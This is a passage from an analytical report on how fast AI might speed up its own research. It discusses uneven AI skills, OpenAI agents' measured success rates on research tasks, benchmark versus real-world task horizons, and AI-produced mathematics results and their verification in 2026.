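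Some forecasters who take the loop seriously still expected a longer wait. Before METR's report, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gave a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs would exist by 2027, rising to 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It called the loop one of the biggest gaps in its forecast, because nobody knows what happens when a laboratory has far more talent than compute. Progress could accelerate sharply or stall completely, and a worldwide compute shortage around 2028 might slow it more than expected.

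## Why ability grows unevenly across skills

How much AI can speed up its own development depends on whether its weakest research skills improve along with its strongest. So far they have often improved at very different rates, and in an order few people would have guessed. In 2024, the best models answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions, but had trouble telling whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a 2025 talk on why such gaps may last, Toner guesses that a four-year-old could count the crossings.

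### Where the unevenness comes from

A model's abilities depend first on the text it was trained on. Programs, textbooks and exam questions exist in enormous quantities, but people seldom write down how they get things done in a particular office. Toner describes a colleague who manages a research centre's finances at Georgetown University, a job that involves several awkward web portals, partly outdated guidance documents, and knowing whom to ask for an exception. Hardly any of this appears in training text. It is also hard to explain to the model when it starts work, because somebody would first have to write it all down. A programmer, by contrast, can paste a program's source files into the model's input.

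After this initial training, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the results, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Edward Sun, who worked on an OpenAI agent that operates a computer, says a model can reliably get better at any task the company can grade (The Decoder, *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*). A program can check a mathematical answer or test code within seconds, but nobody can grade a business strategy until years later. Toner's other example is planning children's summer camps, which doesn't take great intellect but has no obvious score.

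Reinforcement learning can widen the gaps that the training text left. Sun's colleague Issa Fulford notes that it helps only when a model can already do the basics of a task. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, a thousand attempts give it about ten successes to learn from. If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, there is a 99% chance that a thousand attempts will include no successes to reinforce. A model can therefore become much better at one skill than another, even if it started out poor at both.

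Models also learn little on the job. Their weights normally stay fixed while people use them, so what a model works out in one session is lost unless somebody saves it as text for the next. *The Shape of AI*, a late 2025 essay by the management scholar Ethan Mollick on One Useful Thing, calls this a major source of jaggedness. It cites an attempt to measure AI's abilities that found fast progress in reading, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning but very little in memory. Toner doubts that a model could soon replace a senior chemist who has spent 40 or 50 years building and repairing laboratory equipment, even if the job were only to give advice by video call.

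Developers also choose which skills to improve. Fulford says that OpenAI's team starts from the uses it has in mind and designs training tasks for them. A skill may therefore lag only because nobody has tried to train it. Such a gap can close within months once a company decides to work on it, but a skill that nobody can grade may stay weak for much longer.

### Measuring a jagged profile

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose a way to put a number on this unevenness. They compare a model with people on a list of tasks. For each task, they express the model's lead or deficit in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's own scores vary:

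z = (model's score − average human score) ÷ standard deviation of human scores

If human scores follow a bell curve, a z of 1 puts the model ahead of about 84% of people. In the paper's example, any z above 3 counts as 3 and any z below −3 counts as −3, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The list of z values is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of those values:

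J = √[average of (z − mean z)²]

A model has an index of 0 if it beats people by the same margin at everything or trails them by the same margin at everything.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests, AIME (a 15-question mathematics contest) and ARC-AGI-1 (a set of visual puzzles).

| | Human average | Standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
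| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Mean z | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better on both tests and also smoother, because it improved more on the puzzles, where the older one was weak.

As the paper acknowledges, two tests are far too few to describe a model. A model with full marks on both would have z values of 2.50 and 1.57, and thus an index of only 0.47, so any model that nearly masters these tests will look smooth, however uneven its other abilities are. The human groups also differ, since the mathematics scores come from people who are good at mathematics. If both models were compared with ordinary adults instead, they would probably reach the limit of 3 on AIME, and the index would fall from about 2.0 to 1.3 rather than from 1.5 to 0.9.

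A laboratory also can't tell from the index whether it can hand over a whole job. In an invented example, a model has four research skills, each compared with those of professional researchers, and two possible successors.

| Skill | Original | Successor A | Successor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 2 | 3 | 5, counted as 3 |
| Searching the literature | 2 | 3 | 5, counted as 3 |
| Choosing experiments | −1 | 0 | −1 |
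| Learning from past projects | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Mean z | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

Successor A is exactly as jagged as the original but has no skill below the professional average. Successor B programs far better than A, but someone still has to choose its experiments. For a job that needs all four skills, the lowest score in the profile matters more than the index.

The result also depends on how finely the list divides ability. According to Morris and colleagues, psychologists' lists of cognitive abilities have about 10 to 20 broad headings, an American list of work activities has 232, and a European list of skills has about 14,000. With a short list, a good average can hide a serious weakness, but a profile with 14,000 entries is too long for anyone to take in.

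### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

OpenAI's research staff give their AI agents many kinds of work, so the company's records show how uneven the agents' abilities are in real use. According to OpenAI's November report, between March and October 2026 the agents' rate of success without help doubled to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Success varied much more with the kind of work. In the table, the figure for launching training runs comes from OpenAI's own summary, and those for monitoring runs and writing inference and serving code (the software that runs finished models for users) come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rates for the broader categories of communication, analysis and research infrastructure are from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete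 nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and the other two are from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Kind of work, August to October 2026 | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
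| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

These rates are estimates. For an earlier report in September, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that judged from the records whether each task had succeeded. It counted only tasks whose real outcome it could find, which may have raised the success rates if those tasks were also easier. The September rates also included tasks in which people had stepped in, including over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI changed its method for November, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

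TechRadar reports that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting, so even a task that counts as a success can leave work for people. EconoTimes notes that researchers may also have changed which tasks they give the agents as the agents improved, so the rise since March doesn't measure ability alone. The true improvement is larger than the measured rise if researchers now give the agents harder work, and smaller if they have learned to avoid the agents' weak points.

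Task length may explain some of the differences between kinds of work. In October, the success rate was 11 points lower for four-to-eight-hour tasks than for two-to-four-hour tasks, which are about half as long. If each doubling of length lowers the success rate by 11 points, length alone would explain the 54-point gap between monitoring runs and writing serving code only if the coding tasks were about 30 times as long. That is possible, because checking a run may take only minutes, but the kind of work probably matters too.

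The ranking fits the usual explanations only in part. Monitoring a run and answering technical questions mostly involve reading text already on a computer, which suits a language model. But ease of automatic checking can't be all that matters, because code doesn't rank above communication. A program can test whether serving code works and how fast it runs, yet agents fail at three quarters of these tasks. Perhaps the classifier's standard is looser for a written summary than for working code. Serving code may also have to meet many requirements that the person asking never mentions.

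Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) gives some evidence that unstated requirements are hard for models. In the experience of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, models struggle to work out what users want, respect constraints that nobody has stated, and foresee the long-term effects of their changes. FrontierCode 2.0 tests for such failures by grading whether a program's maintainers would accept the model's change, not just whether the change passes the program's own tests.

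OpenAI's researchers think they are still better than AI at picking promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, though these weaknesses in AI are harder to count. Those working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind the company's latest models. Some who work on initial training had developed ideas with an agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ones. These answers depend on people's judgement of their own contribution, but they are consistent with how agents were used in September, when high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what they wrote.

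### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

If agents perform so unevenly on real work, benchmarks may misrepresent how much they can do alone. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam finds that the 80% time horizon at OpenAI is about 16 minutes on real research tasks, while an estimate based on benchmarks is nearly nine hours, or 33 times as long.

The benchmark figures come from a rule of thumb. Among the models that METR tested, a five-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. Forecasters can therefore use the index score of a model that METR hasn't tested to estimate its horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index in a similar way to estimate that the strongest available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours on their own.

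Part of the gap exists because the two measurements use different definitions of human time. METR timed people who were new to each project, and it estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. At that speed, nine hours of work would take a little under an hour, which is still more than three times as long as 16 minutes. The rule of thumb may also widen the gap, since it extends a trend beyond the models METR tested. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is only 15 times the OpenAI figure, and familiarity with the work could explain most of the difference. But by October OpenAI's researchers were probably using stronger models than Mythos Preview, so this comparison understates the gap.

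Naam attributes the rest of the gap mainly to the clear-cut tasks in benchmarks. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, so those problems don't explain the remaining difference.

Naam acknowledges that METR and AI 2027's forecasters both knew about this problem. METR is trying to make its tests more realistic. The forecasters based their scenario on METR's task lengths and warned that real work might give very different results. Naam finds that their original scenario overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

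A forecaster could reply that exponential growth soon makes up for such errors. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. OpenAI's models have been gaining 16.4 points a year on the company's version of the index, which by the rule of thumb means a doubling every 3.7 months. If real horizons grew just as fast, they would reach today's benchmark figure in about a year and a half, and the forecasts would come true that much later than predicted.

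In reply, Naam points to the slow growth of OpenAI's real horizon between June and October. If that continues, the gap between benchmark and real horizons will widen, and the forecasts will be further off each year. But four months is a short period, and a horizon can look flat if staff give better agents harder work of the same length. There is strong evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do alone in a laboratory, but much weaker evidence that the gap will keep growing.

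OpenAI's figures also suggest that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. Naam estimates that agents fail a fifth of tasks that take a person 16 minutes, yet complete nearly half of those that take about ten times as long. The kind of task may predict an agent's success better than its length does.

### One weak step in a strong system

Mollick argues that a single weakness can prevent AI from taking over a job that it mostly does better than people. His main example is a study of Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical trials. With careful prompting and supporting software, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated a whole issue of 12 reviews in two days. The researchers estimated that the same work would take about 12 work-years by traditional methods. The AI screened more than 146,000 citations, read the papers, extracted the data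 and ran the statistics, and it was more accurate than human reviewers.

But the system couldn't open supplementary files or email authors to ask for unpublished data, as human reviewers routinely do. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors in the reviews. Mollick concludes that the process still can't run by itself and needs someone who knows how research is done to handle the exceptions.

Even a small amount of human work would greatly reduce the speedup. Twelve work-years are about 3,000 working days, so finishing in two days is 1,500 times faster. If an expert had to spend 1% of the original effort, or 30 days, on the exceptions, the reviews would take 32 days and the speedup would fall to about 94 times. The study also provides little evidence about how well AI would choose the questions, because the system was repeating and updating reviews that people had already planned.

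A weakness in AI can disappear suddenly. Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied the growth of electrical networks, used the term "reverse salient" for the one problem that holds back a whole system. Mollick applies the term to AI, using slides as his example. For more than a year, models had been able to read sources and summarise them well, but they had to build slides by writing code, and the results were dull. In late 2025, Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image model good enough to draw each slide as a picture. AI could then produce varied, attractive presentations, although users couldn't yet edit them. Mollick therefore advises people to watch for changes in these bottlenecks rather than in benchmark scores.

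OpenAI's success rates can show how much difference a bottleneck makes. Suppose that an experiment needs four steps, each a single task, and that they succeed or fail independently. An agent builds a test environment (29%), launches a run (35%), monitors it (79%) and analyses the results (58%). The chance that it completes all four without help is

0.29 × 0.35 × 0.79 × 0.58 ≈ 5%

Perfect monitoring would raise this only to 6%, while doubling the success rate for building environments would raise it to 9%.

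A laboratory can also rearrange the work instead of waiting for better models. If a person builds the environment and launches the run, the agent completes the other two steps 46% of the time. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey expects companies to do this on a large scale. Existing jobs took shape before AI, and companies now have a reason to make them less messy and easier to divide, so that they can give AI sequences of tasks where it is good at every step. A job that looks impossible to automate now may then become several jobs, most of which AI can do.

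How much AI speeds up AI research depends on whether it is good at the tasks that limit progress. Morris and colleagues cite earlier findings that the main constraint on machine-learning research is writing and running the software, which would make an AI that programs well valuable even if it produced few new ideas. They add that a model unusually good at scheduling experiments and making code efficient could get more experiments out of the same computing power. If experiments are the main constraint, improving those skills would speed up research more than an equal improvement in writing ordinary code.

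### Will the gaps close?

Many forecasts assume the gaps will close. Toner points to the idea of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can do everything a person working from home can do, and to a well-known chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner. He rates GPT-2 as a preschooler and GPT-4 as a smart high-school student, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. According to Mollick, Tomas Pueyo argues instead that AI will always be better at some things than others, but that even its worst skills will eventually be better than ours because human ability hardly changes while AI's keeps rising.

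Toner accepts that AI may surpass people at everything in the long run, but she argues that it will do so at very different times for different skills, and that the order matters. The causes she gives include hostile settings, as well as the difficulty of grading and of giving a model all the information it needs. A scientist who uses AI wants it to succeed, but an agent that deals with the public or works for an army will meet people who try to mislead it. Physical work is another source of unevenness, and many office jobs involve some of it. An event planner, for example, does most of the job on a computer but still has to walk through the venue.

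Test scores are part of the case that AI abilities rise together. Epoch AI's index would be of little use if models regularly gained on some of its benchmarks while losing on others. The rule that links the index to METR's time horizons also suggests that abilities rise together. If one underlying ability drives most of the scores, weak skills should improve whenever models improve overall.

But large differences can remain even when scores rise together. Cognition publishes results for six models on both its new programming test and an earlier version.

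| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The two sets of scores have a correlation of about 0.9, where 1 would mean that either score predicts the other exactly. Yet the gap between the best and worst models grew from less than 8 points to more than 21, and SWE-2 fell from third place to last. The new tasks are larger, with changes that span two thirds more files on average, and the grading is stricter. Six models on two versions of one company's test are little evidence, but they show that similar scores on one test don't guarantee similar ability on harder work of the same kind.

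Models have improved very quickly in some areas where they were weak. In late 2024, the best models solved about 2% of the problems in the FrontierMath test, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest ones to remain beyond AI for at least several years. Little more than a month after the test appeared, OpenAI reported that its o3 model solved 25%, according to *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*. The people who ran the test had not expected such a jump so soon, though it didn't refute Tao's prediction, which was only about the hardest problems. Models improved almost as suddenly at visual puzzles in 2025, when one generation of Gemini models raised the score on ARC-AGI-1 from 41% to 75%.

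Other weaknesses have lasted. AI's memory had hardly improved by late 2025. Cognition still found in October 2026 that models misread what users want, and in November OpenAI's staff still trusted their own judgement of research ideas over AI's. A program can check answers to FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-1, but nobody has a quick, reliable test of research judgement. This supports Toner's view, although OpenAI's agents do better at communication than at code. It doesn't show that AI's judgement will stay weak, and one OpenAI researcher who felt better than AI at recognising good ideas was not at all sure that this would remain true for long.

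Automated AI research might remove the remaining gaps, because AI could then train itself in whatever it does badly. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last but accept that a sufficiently advanced system might do this. To train a model in a new skill, a laboratory needs environments where the model can practise and a way to grade the results. Building such environments is one of the tasks that OpenAI's agents do worst, with a success rate of 29%, so for now people still have to do much of the work of fixing AI's weaknesses. If agents get better at building environments as fast as they improved on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October, that work could soon go much faster, at least for skills that somebody knows how to grade.

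## Fields where work can run at machine speed

AI's speed should matter most in self-contained domains, and mathematics and much of programming come close to that ideal. Steinhardt's 2023 forecast for 2030 gave conditions under which AI would speed up a field most:

- AI is strong, compared with people, at the skills the work needs.
- The work needs no outside data, or only data that someone can collect quickly.
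- The work divides in advance into parts that AI does reliably, or an automatic measure of success can steer it.

Steinhardt thought mathematics research met all of these conditions, because mathematicians need only think and write, and they know when they have proved a theorem. The United States had only about 3,000 mathematicians, so he expected copies of a 2030 model to produce at least ten times their yearly output every few days. In machine learning, he expected people to keep choosing the research directions and evaluating the results.

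### From exam questions to open problems

Tier 4, the hardest level of the FrontierMath test, consists of problems with known answers. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised set of 43 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems between the two tests. But even if errors had made 42% of Tier 4 unsolvable in 2025, a perfect model would have scored 58%, so the errors can't explain most of the rise.

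Progress on unsolved problems came later and more suddenly. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems on a website, replied that GPT-5 had only found published solutions he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

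Seven months later, an OpenAI model really did settle a well-known Erdős problem by disproving the unit-distance conjecture. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results by an early version of Astra. The tokens needed to find them would have cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI gave no figure for problems it had tried without success.

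Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in a company post that OpenAI had tested its models on open problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, he writes, solutions to questions that staff had long thought about appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on the same data. If the figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose only from 40% to 47% between the two models. A modest improvement in prediction came with a large change in what the model could prove. But Pachocki doesn't give solve rates from before and after the upgrade, so the size of that change is hard to judge.

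Other models could also produce some of the August results. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi reports that both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable managed one of the proofs once people asked for it, and argues that the barrier is often just asking the right question. People had also been making progress on at least one of the ten problems. Scientific American quotes the mathematician Fournier-Facio, who points to two recent human papers that had brought the same proof closer.

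### Open problems on a fixed budget

Companies rarely publish their failures, so Epoch AI ran its own test. Bloom chose 68 problems he considered important and difficult from the 652 still unsolved on his site. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models could use an offline library of older papers and some mathematical software, but not the internet.

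To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof, so nobody has to read the proof to know it is valid.

According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other leading models solved none. The two solutions took 15 and 16 hours and cost $218 and $247. Astra's whole run cost about $20,000, so nearly all of the money went to failed attempts.

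Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. It solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every success on problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so none would have been possible under the original budget. But money alone didn't help with the rest, as Astra made 172 further attempts on most of them and solved none. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved, although no success cost more than $1,384.

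The test is harder than ordinary mathematics because proofs must be written in Lean. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet translated into Lean. A model might therefore find a proof but run out of money while translating it.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month.

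### Ten thousand agents and 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's largest known effort on one problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether solutions to these equations can "blow up", with some quantity growing without limit. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that a group of 10,000 agents found a case in which they do.

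According to OpenAI, the agents reached the solution about 88 hours after the first of them started, and Astra needed another 17 hours to formalise it. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens for this problem. A person who thinks at 380 words per minute would need about 2,100 work-years to get through that much text, which is about 70% of a year's work by Steinhardt's 3,000 American mathematicians. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, each wrote only about 41 tokens per second, so the speed came mostly from the number of agents. At Astra's standard price, the tokens would have cost $6.5 million.

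On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. That is about one family of results for every 11 problems. The average result used as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

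Three more results followed on 26 October. One proved the Kakeya conjecture, which is about the space a needle needs to turn in every direction. Another disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain problems. The third concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces.

### What the proofs have and haven't established

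About 42% of the main results in the 6 October release came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The others need human referees. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

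A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

The best-known results all have Lean proofs, but people have examined some much more closely than others. In the table, the times for the Kakeya conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis come from Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026). Those for Yang–Mills theory come from an OpenAI announcement quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026).

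| Result | Time from solution to Lean proof | Human examination |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations | 17 hours | A Cambridge team found that the Lean proof and the paper differ |
| Kakeya conjecture | 1 day | OpenAI published the proof for experts to study |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (disproof) | 1 day | Three named experts were to lead the checking |
| Yang–Mills theory (existence) | 37 days | Five physicists accepted the result on 10 November |

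*OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the Cambridge team, led by Anders Hansen, thinks the Navier–Stokes code does contain a correct solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the machine check supports the claim that the problem is solved, but not the argument in the paper.

The Yang–Mills case shows why people still have to read the formal statement. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was really Yang–Mills theory. The five physicists devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof.

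Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that people accepted the result without claiming to fully understand the 1,147-page prose version. The proof covers only the first half of the Millennium Prize Problem. The other half, the "mass gap", remains open, and the physicist Edward Witten guesses that a solution is still far off.

Understanding a proof may take much longer than checking it. The 6 October release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. The proof has a Lean certificate, but the day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had yet understood it or almost any of the other proofs. Mathematicians usually learn methods from a proof that they can apply to other problems, and they don't learn any from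 a certificate.

### How automatic checking saves time

The automatic feedback in Steinhardt's condition mattered less for finding these proofs than one might expect. OpenAI's model formalised the August results only after finding them. Automatic grading probably helped to train the model, but the model often didn't need it during the search, and Lean helped more once the model had an answer.

Suppose a mathematician would need 1,000 hours to find a proof and a referee another 80 to check it. A model finds the proof in three hours. With a human referee, the total falls from 1,080 hours to 83, a speedup of 13, even though the search is 333 times faster. If the model instead spends 17 hours formalising the proof and a person spends four confirming that the formal statement is the right one, the total is 24 hours and the speedup is 45.

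The saving is even larger for failed attempts. A laboratory that tries 4,000 problems may get thousands of plausible but wrong proofs. Even at one day per proof, an expert would need about 12 working years to reject 3,000 of them, while Lean does this automatically.

Formalising mathematics takes time and money. It took 37 days for Yang–Mills theory, and Epoch AI's agents had to pay for it from their $300 budget. It also depends on how much mathematics people have already translated into Lean. In fields where little has been translated, human referees may remain faster for some time.

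### Software

Software is easiest to check automatically when it is a port, a rewrite of an existing program in another language, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, used AI agents to port it. The port was 535,496 lines long and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, but nobody did the same port by hand for comparison. A programmer who wrote 100 finished lines a day would need about 5,350 working days, which makes the agents almost 490 times as fast. A team of 20 who each wrote 500 lines a day would need 54 days, which makes the agents about five times as fast. The estimated speedup therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed size and pace of the human team. Porting also skips much of the slow work of writing new software, such as deciding what it should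 do.

*When AI builds itself* describes an Anthropic test in which Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude's version ran about 3 times as fast as the original, and by April 2026 it ran about 52 times as fast. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make the program run 4 times as fast.

The 52 compares two programs, so it doesn't show how much faster Claude works than a person. Nor does Claude work 13 times as fast just because 52 is 13 times 4. Calculating Claude's speed advantage would require knowing how long a person needs to reach 52, and the human figure covers only up to eight hours.

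Running the experiment 52 times faster would make the ten-day research cycle described earlier only about 1.6 times faster. The experiment takes four of the ten days, so the cycle would still take about six.

Faster code also lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. If all its experiments ran 52 times as fast, the Cobb–Douglas formula with equal weights would put research at √52, or about 7, times its current pace. But a large laboratory is unlikely to find such a gain in its own training code, which specialists have tuned for years. If Claude made that code 1.3 times as fast, the pace would rise by only about 14%.

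### Choosing problems and judging answers

Mathematics and programming are self-contained only after someone has decided what to prove or build. Bloom needed expert judgement to select 68 problems from 652, and he and Epoch AI both call such choices subjective. OpenAI also had to decide which of the model's results were significant enough to publish.

Experts don't always agree with such decisions. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his area and thought only seven seemed relevant, one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expects the community to take time to accept the results.

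Poor writing adds to the delay. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems, found it unintelligible, and would have thrown it away as a journal editor.

AI may also be taking over some of the work of choosing questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because these were too specialised, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this, so it remains a guess. Even if the mathematicians are right, people would still have to decide which answers deserve their attention.

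### Multiples without a baseline

Nobody can calculate a reliable speedup for the most impressive results, because nobody knows how long people would have needed. Erdős, who posed the problems in Epoch AI's test, died in 1996, so they are at least 30 years old. Dividing 30 years by Astra's 16 hours gives a factor of about 16,000, but that counts all the time a problem went unsolved as time spent working on it. Mathematicians may have spent thousands of hours on one of these problems and hardly any on another.

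How much the agents sped up work on the Navier–Stokes problem depends on the baseline. The prize had been on offer for 26 years, about 2,600 times as long as the agents' 88 hours. But OpenAI started its effort after hearing a rumour connected with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and it believed that they also had a solution. If they did, the agents brought the answer forward by very little. Buckmaster and Alpöge also allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies. Because Alpöge works for an AI company, the pair's effort may not show what people can do without AI.

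People were making progress on the Unique Games Conjecture too. Three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of an AI proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat* (2026).

A model could plausibly find a proof hundreds of times faster than people, if the proof is one it is able to find. For finished and checked work, the invented example suggests a speedup in the tens, and human refereeing lowers it further. An estimate of the speedup for mathematics as a whole would also have to account for the roughly ten in eleven problems that produced no published family of results, and for the time mathematicians need to understand and use the results from the others.

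Pachocki thinks a similar "avalanche" of advances could come in the initial training of deep learning models as soon as 2027, because researchers in the field have often overlooked simple ideas for years. He concedes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. AI research meets Steinhardt's condition on skills and often the one on automatic feedback, but its data can be slow to collect.

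## Work that waits on experiments, people and institutions

The faster AI thinks, the more the waiting share matters. Amdahl's law gives these speedups for two fields, one that spends 1% of its time on unavoidable waiting and one that spends 30%:

| Speed of thinking | Waiting share 1% | Waiting share 30% | Ratio between the fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human | 9.2 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 100 times | 50 | 3.3 | 15 |
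| 1,000 times | 91 | 3.3 | 27 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 3.3 | 30 |

Suppose each field has a project that used to take ten years. If thinking becomes ten times faster, the first project takes 13 months and the second takes 3.7 years. Another tenfold speedup cuts the first to about ten weeks but saves less than eight months on the second, because its three years of waiting remain.

Both shares are hypothetical, and small shares are hard to estimate accurately enough for a reliable forecast. If the first field's true share were 2% instead of 1%, thinking a hundred times faster would speed it up 34 times instead of 50. The same one-point error would make almost no difference in the second field. Forecasts for the fastest fields therefore depend most on minor delays that people rarely record, such as a few days' wait for a colleague's opinion.

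### Where the delays come from

Amodei discusses such limits in terms of "marginal returns to intelligence", by analogy with the returns economists calculate for labour or land. The term means how much more a task yields with a little more intelligence. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive summary of the argument, lists five factors that limit these returns: the time experiments take, missing data, the complexity of some systems, people, and the laws of physics.

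Experiments are the most obvious source of delay, because cells divide and patients respond at their own pace. Researchers also have to wait for scarce equipment, and building more of it is slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says a power plant or high-tech factory usually takes one to three years to build, and cites Tesla's Shanghai plant, built in ten months, as an extreme case.

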